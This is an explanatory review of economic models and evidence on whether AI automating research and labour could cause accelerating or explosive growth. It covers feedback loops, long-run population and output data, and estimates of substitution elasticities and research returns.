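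The table uses an invented example with two sectors, AI software and all other technology. It shows how much further progress a 1 per cent improvement eventually causes, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| | Further progress in software | Further progress in other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves by 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Other technology improves by 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

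The first row represents technological feedback, in which better AI does more research of both kinds. The second represents economic feedback, in which better factories and power stations raise output and pay for more computers. Without economic feedback, a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to another 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent, with the gains shrinking towards zero.

With both rows, the improvement in software also produces 0.4 per cent more progress elsewhere. Other technology amplifies this through its own feedback to 0.57 per cent (0.4 divided by 1 − 0.3), which in turn improves software by 0.23 per cent. The total return to software is 1.03 per cent, and growth accelerates. (With many sectors, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of responses exceeds one.)

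Forethought adds up the λ/β of each loop as a shortcut. This is correct if software and chips each raise the labour available for both kinds of research in the same proportion. A software loop with a λ/β of 0.6 and a chip-design loop with a λ/β of 0.5 would each slow down alone but would accelerate together.

Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, the paper gives rough estimates of the chance that each set of loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and 90 per cent for the full set, which includes robots that build chip factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so any improvement in the robots pushes the return above one. This is the AK argument again, and it explains why the last estimate is so high. The robot loop is also the slowest, since it requires building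 physical factories.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Models of the software loop usually start after AI has taken over all AI research. They also treat the quantity of researchers as a substitute for their quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the scientist who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

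Tadepalli's model divides AI research into complementary tasks, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power both constant. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, the explosion requires both

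λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers, AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and σ is 0.5. However efficient the AI becomes, the laboratory can never do more research than 100,000 people could, because humans have to do the other 10 per cent. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose instead that AI can do nearly every task, but the chips can do only as much work as 9,000 people. The limit is then the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and automating more tasks only divides the same computing capacity among more of them.

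The efficiency condition is essentially the usual test for the software loop. The capability condition is new, and matters as long as some tasks still need humans. AI never automates every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that need humans shrinks fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws, and the efficiency condition is usually the harder one to meet.

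Neither condition includes the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. This is a serious omission because even if AI researchers have many good ideas, a shortage of chips may limit how quickly they can test them.

### Learning from data instead of research

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a singularity that occurs without any researchers. In the model, producing something generates data about how to do it, as when a delivery firm records its drivers' routes. The data make machines better at tasks they already do and allow them to take over new ones. More output generates more data, which do not wear out.

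The model is essentially an AK economy in which A, the productivity of capital, rises with output, for example in proportion to Y^ω. Capital accumulation raises output, output produces data, and data make capital accumulate faster. Output becomes infinite in finite time for any positive ω, even if data have steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Capital accumulation and data production would each produce only finite growth alone. In the version without capital accumulation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly, so people continue to do some of them for a long time.

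Nordhaus derived a similar singularity by assuming that capital's productivity improves steadily and that capital and labour are gross substitutes. Farboodi and colleagues derive theirs without either assumption. It can occur even when tasks are complements, because data eventually make machines good enough to take over all of them. In their model, workers train the machines that replace them, and wages stagnate in the long run.

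The size of ω matters much more than the existence of the infinity. Suppose that A in the earlier AK example starts at 0.4 and rises with output. Growth then reaches 30 per cent when output is about six times its starting level if ω is 0.5, but about a million times if ω is 0.1, and resource limits would surely have intervened before then. The model also ignores natural resources, and the version with capital accumulation treats all tasks as equally easy to automate, so the last tasks are automated sooner than they might be in reality.

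### Research that cannot run in parallel

The ratio λ/β doesn't determine how much faster technology initially grows when research effort increases. A ratio of one third could mean λ = 1 and β = 3, or λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Ten times as many researchers would initially make technology grow ten times as fast in the first case, but only 26 per cent faster in the second. Trammell and Korinek note that the best-known estimates cannot distinguish between these cases, so the temporary surge from automated research might be very large or barely noticeable.

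In some models, extra researchers cannot raise the growth rate above a fixed ceiling, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. For example, if a plant-breeding project takes nine months of work that researchers can share and three months of waiting for seedlings, even an unlimited number of researchers could make it only four times as fast. If all research were like this, technology growth could rise from 1 per cent a year to at most 4 per cent.

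Better technology might raise the ceiling, because faster computers complete a sequence of calculations sooner and simulations can replace some experiments. AI systems may also coordinate more easily than people. Trammell and Korinek think we can only speculate about how fast the ceiling would rise. The rate probably differs between software, where many experiments take hours, and medicine, where it can take years to see whether a patient has benefited.

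### Short-lived profits from innovation

Firms may also lack a reason to innovate ever faster. In models based on the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, an inventor earns profits only until someone invents something better. Suppose a new battery costs $100 million to develop and earns $20 million a year. Ignoring interest, the developer needs five years to recover the cost. If firms expected a rival to replace the battery after two years, none would develop it. Innovations therefore arrive just slowly enough for developers to recover their costs, even if the economy has plenty of research machines.

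Aghion and colleagues show that AI could slow growth or even end it. In their example, innovation takes two steps and AI speeds up only one of them. Faster imitation or improvement at that step shortens the time during which human work on the other step is rewarded, so people stop doing that work.

The incentive problem in these models is real, but the ceiling depends on research costs. If AI cut the cost of developing the battery to $40 million, two years of profits would cover it. Innovation could then keep accelerating as long as research costs fell relative to profits. A government could also fund research directly, without needing a monopoly profit from it.

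### Bottlenecks inside research

Research consists of many tasks, and machines may be unable to do some of them. Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to the production of ideas. If machines automate half of all research tasks and no more, each researcher does the work of four with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, just as each worker did in production. If λ is 1 and β is 3, the level of technology is eventually 59 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, but growth returns to its old rate.

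If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently higher but does not accelerate. Automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes effective research labour grow by 2 per cent a year, even with no new researchers. At the same λ and β, technology would then grow by 0.67 per cent a year.

These results take the pace of automation as given. In Tadepalli's model, automation speeds up as AI improves, and the bottlenecks can shrink fast enough for an explosion. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will get better at automating research tasks as it improves, or will reach some that remain hard to automate. For example, better AI may help automate the design of an experiment but do little to automate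 getting permission to run it on people.

An explosion in software might also remain confined to software. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time while physical tasks remain essential. If physical productivity doesn't change, the direct effect on output may be modest, as it was when cognitive work became free in the task models. Output becomes infinite only if the AI can also speed up innovation in physical work without limit. Anyone who predicts an economic singularity from a software singularity needs this additional claim about physical innovation, which is harder to defend than the software singularity itself.

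### How short an AI generation can become

All these equations model progress as continuous, with each improvement instantly helping to produce the next. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 in ten years. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement is also finite, however large. Growth can still be super-exponential. For instance, an equation that gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time gives double-exponential growth when each generation takes the same time.

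In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which artificial researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Now thinking twice as fast, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling must take at least a month, speed never becomes infinite, but after just under four years it is doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year. A minimum doubling time therefore rules out the singularity but does little to keep growth slow unless the minimum is long.

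Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of useful changes. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

He considers it plausible that AI progress would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, continue at a fast exponential rate once that time could fall no further, and then level off. Progress could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because current chips or neural networks could not be improved further, or because the AI lacked data about some kinds of work.

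## Evidence from long-run economic history

The loop in which ideas lead to more researchers, who produce more ideas, may have operated once before, with people in place of machines. Until about 150 years ago, better technology mostly allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. If this account is right, population and output should have grown faster as they got larger. Several researchers have looked for this pattern in very long data series, and some have extrapolated it into the future.

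### A hyperbola for world population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The three authors, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, thought that people might do better in larger numbers because they can communicate and cooperate. They fitted the curve

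population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

Since the exponent is almost one, the population doubles each time the time left before the curve reaches infinity halves. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The curve reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and the authors chose Friday the 13th. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

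The curve predicted population well for another generation. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the population was still above the curve's prediction. But for 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, more than three times the true number. On the predicted date, the population was a little over eight billion.

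### People and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived such a curve from two economic assumptions. The first is Malthusian. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × p^α,

where A is technology, p is the population and α is now the exponent on labour. Income per person is A/p^(1−α). If the population grows until income is back at subsistence, p^(1−α) has to rise in proportion to A, so

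population growth = technology growth/(1 − α).

If land's share of income, 1 − α, is one third, the population grows three times as fast as technology.

The second assumption is that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, and that each person is equally likely to have one. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast, so technology growth is g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two together gives

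population growth = g/(1 − α) × p.

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the hyperbolic path with e = 1. The equation applies to the world rather than to single countries because ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use technology from everywhere.

His population figures go back a million years. The last column of the table shows the growth rate divided by the population, which should be constant if the model is right.

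| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

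The last column varies by a factor of about seven while the population grows 36,000-fold. In Kremer's main regression, each extra billion people goes with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The estimate is almost the same if he uses only the data after 200 BC.

Random errors in the population figures would work against this result. If historians underestimate the population in one year, growth from that year to the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. The result would be less reliable if historians had believed that population growth accelerates and filled gaps in the data accordingly. Kremer found no sign of this in his main source, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who described population as jumping after major inventions and then levelling off.

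### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several regions of the world and almost ended contact between them. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
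|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

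This is suggestive, but four or five regions is a very small sample, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The model also matches the order of the regions' population densities better than it matches the densities themselves. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to assume that population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in his world data. Even then, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

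### A random model of world output

Population is a poor measure of the economy once people start getting richer, so later work uses gross world product. DeLong (1998) produced the first series covering a million years by multiplying population by estimated income per person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a new series using the economic historian Angus Maddison's income estimates as far back as AD 1. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year. The output figures for this earliest period are therefore population multiplied by a constant, so they provide no test independent of the population data.

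Roughly, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where B does the same job as e on the hyperbolic path, s measures investment and δ is usually negative because knowledge and equipment decay. The shocks matter because their effects accumulate. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman can therefore simulate thousands of alternative histories and see how unusual the real one was.

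Using 36 observations since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. If he extends the data back a million years, the median becomes 2041, or 2060 if he also uses annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950. If he ends the original data in 2000, the median is 2031, and with DeLong's series up to the same year it is 2022, which has already passed. Shifting the ancient figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty changes the median much less, to 2043 or 2050. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2043.

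The fitted equation implies a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. This number is not credible, because it holds only if the equation is correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69.

Some evidence suggests that the model is wrong, or at least incomplete. Output was higher than it predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen increasingly below its predictions since 1960. Ignoring shocks and decay, an economy with B = 0.55 that was 28 years from infinite output in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. The actual rate was about 3 per cent, which with the same exponent would put infinite output near 2080.

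The choice of series also matters. The model gives a median explosion date of 2175 when fitted to population alone. It fails when fitted to income per person, because the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BC. An equation with one variable cannot easily reproduce millennia of subsistence incomes followed by a sudden rise. Roodman accepts that the model leaves much out, including the Malthusian link between income and population.

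His theoretical point may matter more than the date. He shows that if every input to production depends on output, the economy essentially never grows at a constant positive rate, but either shrinks or accelerates. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that something, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. So economists need to explain steady growth at least as much as acceleration.

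### A few separate eras

In a smooth hyperbolic model of growth, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations around one trend. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) instead models them as changes from one constant growth rate to another. Its preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of the economy |
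|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This curve misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison overstates the advantage of the eras model, because its curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three. The model also predicts recent growth poorly. Because its industrial transition is gradual, growth around 2020 should have been half-way between the farming and industrial rates, or between 5 and 6 per cent a year. Like the hyperbola, it gives a present growth rate nearly twice the real one.

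Hanson calculates that output would double every one to three weeks if another era sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did. A doubling every two weeks would multiply output 67 million-fold in a year. The estimate is based on only three earlier jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting societies. His preferred version of the model gives two estimates for when the new era would begin, 1976 and 1996. A simpler version gives later dates, including 2032 and 2066.

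Dividing history into separate growth eras therefore gives no more reason to expect steady growth than fitting a hyperbola does. Roodman, replying to a critic of hyperbolic models, adds that a sequence of eras also leads to a singularity if each is shorter and faster-growing than the last. Someone who expects growth to stay near its present rate has to believe that the sequence has ended.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

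In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources and concluded that most pre-modern growth figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He agrees that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a single transition fits the data at least as well.

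The older trend depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. With 170 million people in that year, population growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year over the previous ten thousand years to 0.061 per cent between AD 1 and 1500. If the true number was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. The higher figure is well within the range of expert opinion. Another series that Kremer reproduces, by the demographer John Durand, has 300 million people in AD 1.

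In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this but argued that, even without the doubtful figures, good data since 1500 show growth accelerating over several centuries. He said a model with three constant growth rates fits those centuries terribly, and its extra parameters should count against it. Garfinkel replied that early growth may not have followed any neat curve. He thinks it was most likely irregular and stayed below some rough upper limit.

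Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to output (B = 1), whereas any B above zero leads to a singularity. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one in ten chance of output at least as high as the actual 1820 level. This suggests that growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier trend, but not by enough to rule out that trend.

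Both sides expect growth to have accelerated between 1500 and 1900, so growth in that period is weak evidence on whether the acceleration was a single long transition. Growth before 1500 could settle the question, but the figures for that period are guesses. Garfinkel's doubts are a good reason to give little weight to any particular date, but they don't settle whether growth could accelerate again.

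### Why richer societies stopped multiplying

Kremer's simple model assumes that the population adjusts immediately to better technology, but families can have only so many children. If land earns one third of income and technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, population growth of 0.3 per cent a year keeps people at subsistence. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population would have to grow by 3 per cent, and the world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent. Once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, incomes have to rise.

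As people got richer, they had fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons, including that higher wages mean parents, especially women, give up more income when they care for children, and that parents invest more in each child's education. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Demographers call the change from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

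Davidson dates the break in the loop to around 1880, after which extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The number of researchers could still grow, but no longer as an automatic result of higher output. Semi-endogenous models predict that growth stops accelerating once the loop breaks, and growth in the leading economies did stop accelerating at about that time.

The same account thus explains both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steadier century that followed, though it doesn't explain everything. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed fairly constant. A rising share of people in research may have hidden the effect of slower population growth so far, but if population growth sets the long-run pace, incomes should eventually grow more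 slowly too. Davidson therefore also regards stagnation this century as highly plausible.

### Machines in the place of people

AI could restore this feedback loop. If machines can do the work of people, including research, then more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. This loop has no equivalent of the demographic transition, because investors build more machines when it is profitable. It could also run faster than the old one, because a child takes about 20 years to become a worker, while a company can start a copy of an AI system as soon as it has a chip to run it on.

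Davidson argues that since the old loop produced super-exponential growth, we should expect the same from the new one by default. How strong this argument is depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Jones's research equation in place of the simple one, the growth rate of the population is proportional to

p^(λ − β(1−α)).

Kremer combined his historical estimate with modern growth rates and got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which puts the returns to research (λ/β) at 2. The best-known modern estimate is only one third. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a land share of one third, the exponent is zero, so the population would have grown at a constant rate. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

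This objection is weaker against the AI loop than against the historical one. In an economy where machines do all the work, the same formula applies to machines, and land's share might be 5 per cent instead of a third. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the exponent is then 0.85, and growth is hyperbolic. The case for the new loop therefore depends on whether machines can replace people, not on whether Kremer was right about the past.

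The comparison between past population growth and AI is weaker than it looks, because an additional person could, with some training, do nearly any job that people did, while an additional AI system may be an excellent programmer but unable to repair a roof. In task models, the tasks that AI cannot do are weak links that limit output. Population growth never created such weak links, so we cannot use ten thousand years of it to estimate how much partial automation would achieve.

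Electricity and computing are closer precedents, and American growth stayed near 2 per cent through both. In Davidson's theory, growth did not speed up because motors and computers took over some tasks but could not replace researchers or most workers, so the loop stayed broken. This is reasonable, although the same explanation could be given for any technology that failed to speed up growth. For the near future, Davidson puts more weight on the recent trend, because the data are newer and better, and he gives the long acceleration more weight over longer periods.

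### Extrapolating to something new

The long record makes it hard to argue that growth could never become ten times faster. In the series Davidson uses, annual growth of world output first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900. Even if the first of these figures is badly wrong, growth before the Industrial Revolution was far below today's. People in 1400 who extrapolated from their own century would not have predicted the later acceleration.

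A fitted curve is much less informative about causes. Before the demographic transition, population, output and technology all rose together, so a curve fitted to any of them would look much the same whichever was driving growth. The population hyperbola failed because families changed their behaviour, which no one could have predicted from the 24 estimates. Roodman's projected date of 2047 has the same weakness. None of his observations comes from an economy in which machines could replace people, so his data would look the same whether AI was about to do so or never would.

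Evidence about the new loop has to come from observing the loop itself, and it may come late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI software as improving in separate steps that arrive at random times, and gives a formula for how many steps an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from a constant pace. If each step makes the software 10 per cent better and λ exceeds β by 0.39, the paper's illustrative value, the formula gives about 29 steps at a 5 per cent error rate. By then the software is already 16 times as good as at the start. The formula assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows the original pace exactly.

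Li and colleagues show that, in their model, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If a forecast made ten years ahead could easily be wrong by three years, one made a year ahead could just as easily be wrong by about four months.

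## Evidence from present-day economic data

Whether AI could bring explosive growth depends heavily on how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Modern statistics on wages, investment and research spending provide more evidence on both questions than ancient population figures, which provide little. However, the modern statistics cover only the machines and researchers that economies already have.

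### How easily machines have replaced workers

In the simplest models, capital can drive growth without more or better workers only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, ε, is above one. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 estimates of ε from 121 studies. Their average is 0.9, close enough to one to make the convenient Cobb–Douglas function look reasonable.

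Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is far too high, mainly because of publication bias. Noisy data should push estimates up as often as down, so imprecise estimates should have the same average as precise ones. In this literature the imprecise estimates tend to be larger, which suggests that researchers often left low ones unpublished. Correcting for this reduces the mean to 0.5. They then give more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use data on the return to capital as well as on wages. This lowers the mean to 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches up to 0.6. They admit that the choice of the best methods is partly subjective, but even before this second adjustment the mean is well below one.

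All these estimates need an assumption that the data cannot supply. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that capital per worker in the American private sector grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages rose by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of using capital. Firms may have responded strongly to the change in prices, or they may have responded weakly while technology changed in a way that made them want more machines anyway. The following table shows three combinations of price response and technological change that fit these figures equally well.

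| Elasticity ε | Annual growth in the productivity of capital (A) | Annual growth in the productivity of workers (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

*Calculated from Young's figures, with TFP growth of 0.58 per cent a year and a labour share of 59 per cent.*

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that no amount of such data can separate the elasticity from the direction of technical change. Young addresses this problem by assuming that random shocks to the productivity of capital and of workers are unrelated. He calls the assumption "heroic", though his main conclusions hold when he relaxes it. He estimates that ε is around one half. Jones and Tonetti summarise the estimates in an earlier draft as 0.4 to 0.5.

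In the task models, the negative figures in the first two rows can be a side effect of automation, which spreads the same capital over more tasks even while every machine improves. A low elasticity is therefore compatible with rapid technical progress, so the fact that machines have not got worse since 1987 is not enough reason to believe in a high elasticity.

It is much less clear that a past elasticity will apply to future AI, because the estimates describe how firms chose between workers and the lorries, looms and computers that existed at the time. If an oven cannot knead dough, even a very cheap oven will not replace the baker, and data from bakeries will show a low elasticity. That elasticity would change if bakeries could buy a machine that kneads.

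Some evidence suggests that how easily capital substitutes for labour already depends on the type of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian separates computers, communications equipment and intellectual property from traditional capital. He finds that the first group is a gross substitute for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. One would expect this pattern if digital capital could do more of what people do. But the data in an earlier version of the paper cover nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, almost entirely before generative AI. An elasticity slightly above one for software and computers also would not mean that they could replace workers in every essential task.

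### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimate of the returns to research, λ/β, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). It divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the United States this number rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell about 41-fold. If λ is one, β is about 3.1 and λ/β is about one third.

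Their result for computer chips looks similar but has the opposite implication. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold. So ideas got harder to find here too. But on a steady growth path, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, that is about 35 per cent a year divided by 7 per cent, or 5. Chips became millions of times as dense while the required effort rose only 18-fold, so each doubling of density made the next only slightly harder.

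This comparison depends heavily on the units. If the useful work a chip can do rises only with the square root of its transistor count, the growth rate of useful technology halves and λ/β is 2.5.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate a ratio of about three fifths for the whole economy by allowing for changes in who becomes a researcher. The most able people tend to go into research first, so the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands. Counting researchers therefore overstates the growth in research effort. Raising the ratio from one third to three fifths implies that effective effort grew only a little over half as fast as in the usual figures. Three fifths is still too low for automated research to cause a singularity while people do all the other work. But with population growth of 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth from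 0.6 to 1.5 per cent a year, three times the rate it would reach with a ratio of one third.

Estimates of λ/β for AI software are often above one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software in several fields of computer science has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, λ/β exceeds one unless research effort at least triples every year.

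Research effort is harder to define for software than for most fields, because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose that each year the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent and the computing power for experiments quadruples. If only researchers matter, λ/β is about 6. If researchers and computing power matter equally, it is 1.4. But the software loop is supposed to run on a fixed stock of chips, so only the researchers' half of the effort would grow. The relevant ratio is then 0.7, and the loop would slow down.

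Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments when software becomes twice as efficient, both halves of the effort grow and the ratio returns to 1.4. This reply is reasonable for small experiments that resemble the old ones, but weaker if the important experiments have to be as large as the latest models, which have kept growing. Whether software has returns above or below one may therefore depend on how AI laboratories use their chips, which outsiders know little about.

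Spillovers make all the estimates for single industries less certain. Chip makers have relied on advances in optics, chemistry and design software that others paid for. If research in those fields grew faster than research in the chip industry, the ratio of 5 partly reflects their work, and automating chip research alone would achieve less than the ratio suggests. Better chips also helped every industry that used them, and a narrow measure of the chip industry's progress leaves those gains out. The estimate for the whole American economy avoids the problem of spillovers between industries but not between countries, since American firms also use foreign ideas.

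Steady growth also identifies only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A sudden change in research effort could separate them. Suppose technology grows by 1 per cent a year and research effort suddenly doubles, then resumes its normal growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology growth jumps to 2 per cent, and half of the increase disappears within 14 years. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, growth rises only to 1.07 per cent, but half of that increase remains after two centuries. In practice the two cases are hard to distinguish, because research effort has risen gradually, its effects take years to appear, and other factors make productivity growth vary by far more than 0.07 percentage points from year to year.

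### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti start from the task model, so they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. Official statistics do not record this, so they searched the literature with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model looks up sources and writes a report.

They first asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, such as attaching tyres in car making. Each task had to be one that people could do by hand and that firms already did in 1950. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average across tasks. On this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950, and since then have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, machines would have been doing about 80 per cent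 of tasks by 2023.

The rest of the calculation is short:

- The measured productivity of workers, B, grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023.
- Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises B by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ = 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. This explains all the growth in B and leaves about −0.1 per cent for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources of progress.
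- TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so 1.3 points must come from machines improving faster than people. Machines' tasks earn 35 per cent of income, so the gap in the rate of improvement is 1.3/0.35, or about 3.6 percentage points a year before rounding.

The gap is at least 3 points in every sector Jones and Tonetti study, and 9.5 in computer making. These figures are lower limits if firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard and slow are often easy for machines.

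In this model, growth gets no boost at the moment a machine replaces a worker, because firms switch when the two cost the same. If a machine can do a clerk's work for $20 an hour and the clerk also costs $20, replacing the clerk saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, and with a gap of 3.6 points a year, the machine does about twice as much after 20 years as the clerk would have done for the same money.

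Jones and Tonetti estimate the total effect of automation by calculating what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Because tasks are complements, the machines' share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost zero as they improved, instead of rising to 42 per cent. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, leaving TFP about 12 per cent higher in 2023 than in 1950 instead of 140 per cent higher. The losses in individual sectors are smaller, ranging from 20 per cent in computers to 57 per cent in motor vehicles, partly because the calculation for most sectors freezes automation in 1987 rather than 1950.

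If this is right, AI will raise growth mostly by taking over new tasks. Once AI writes most code, getting better at coding would add much less to growth.

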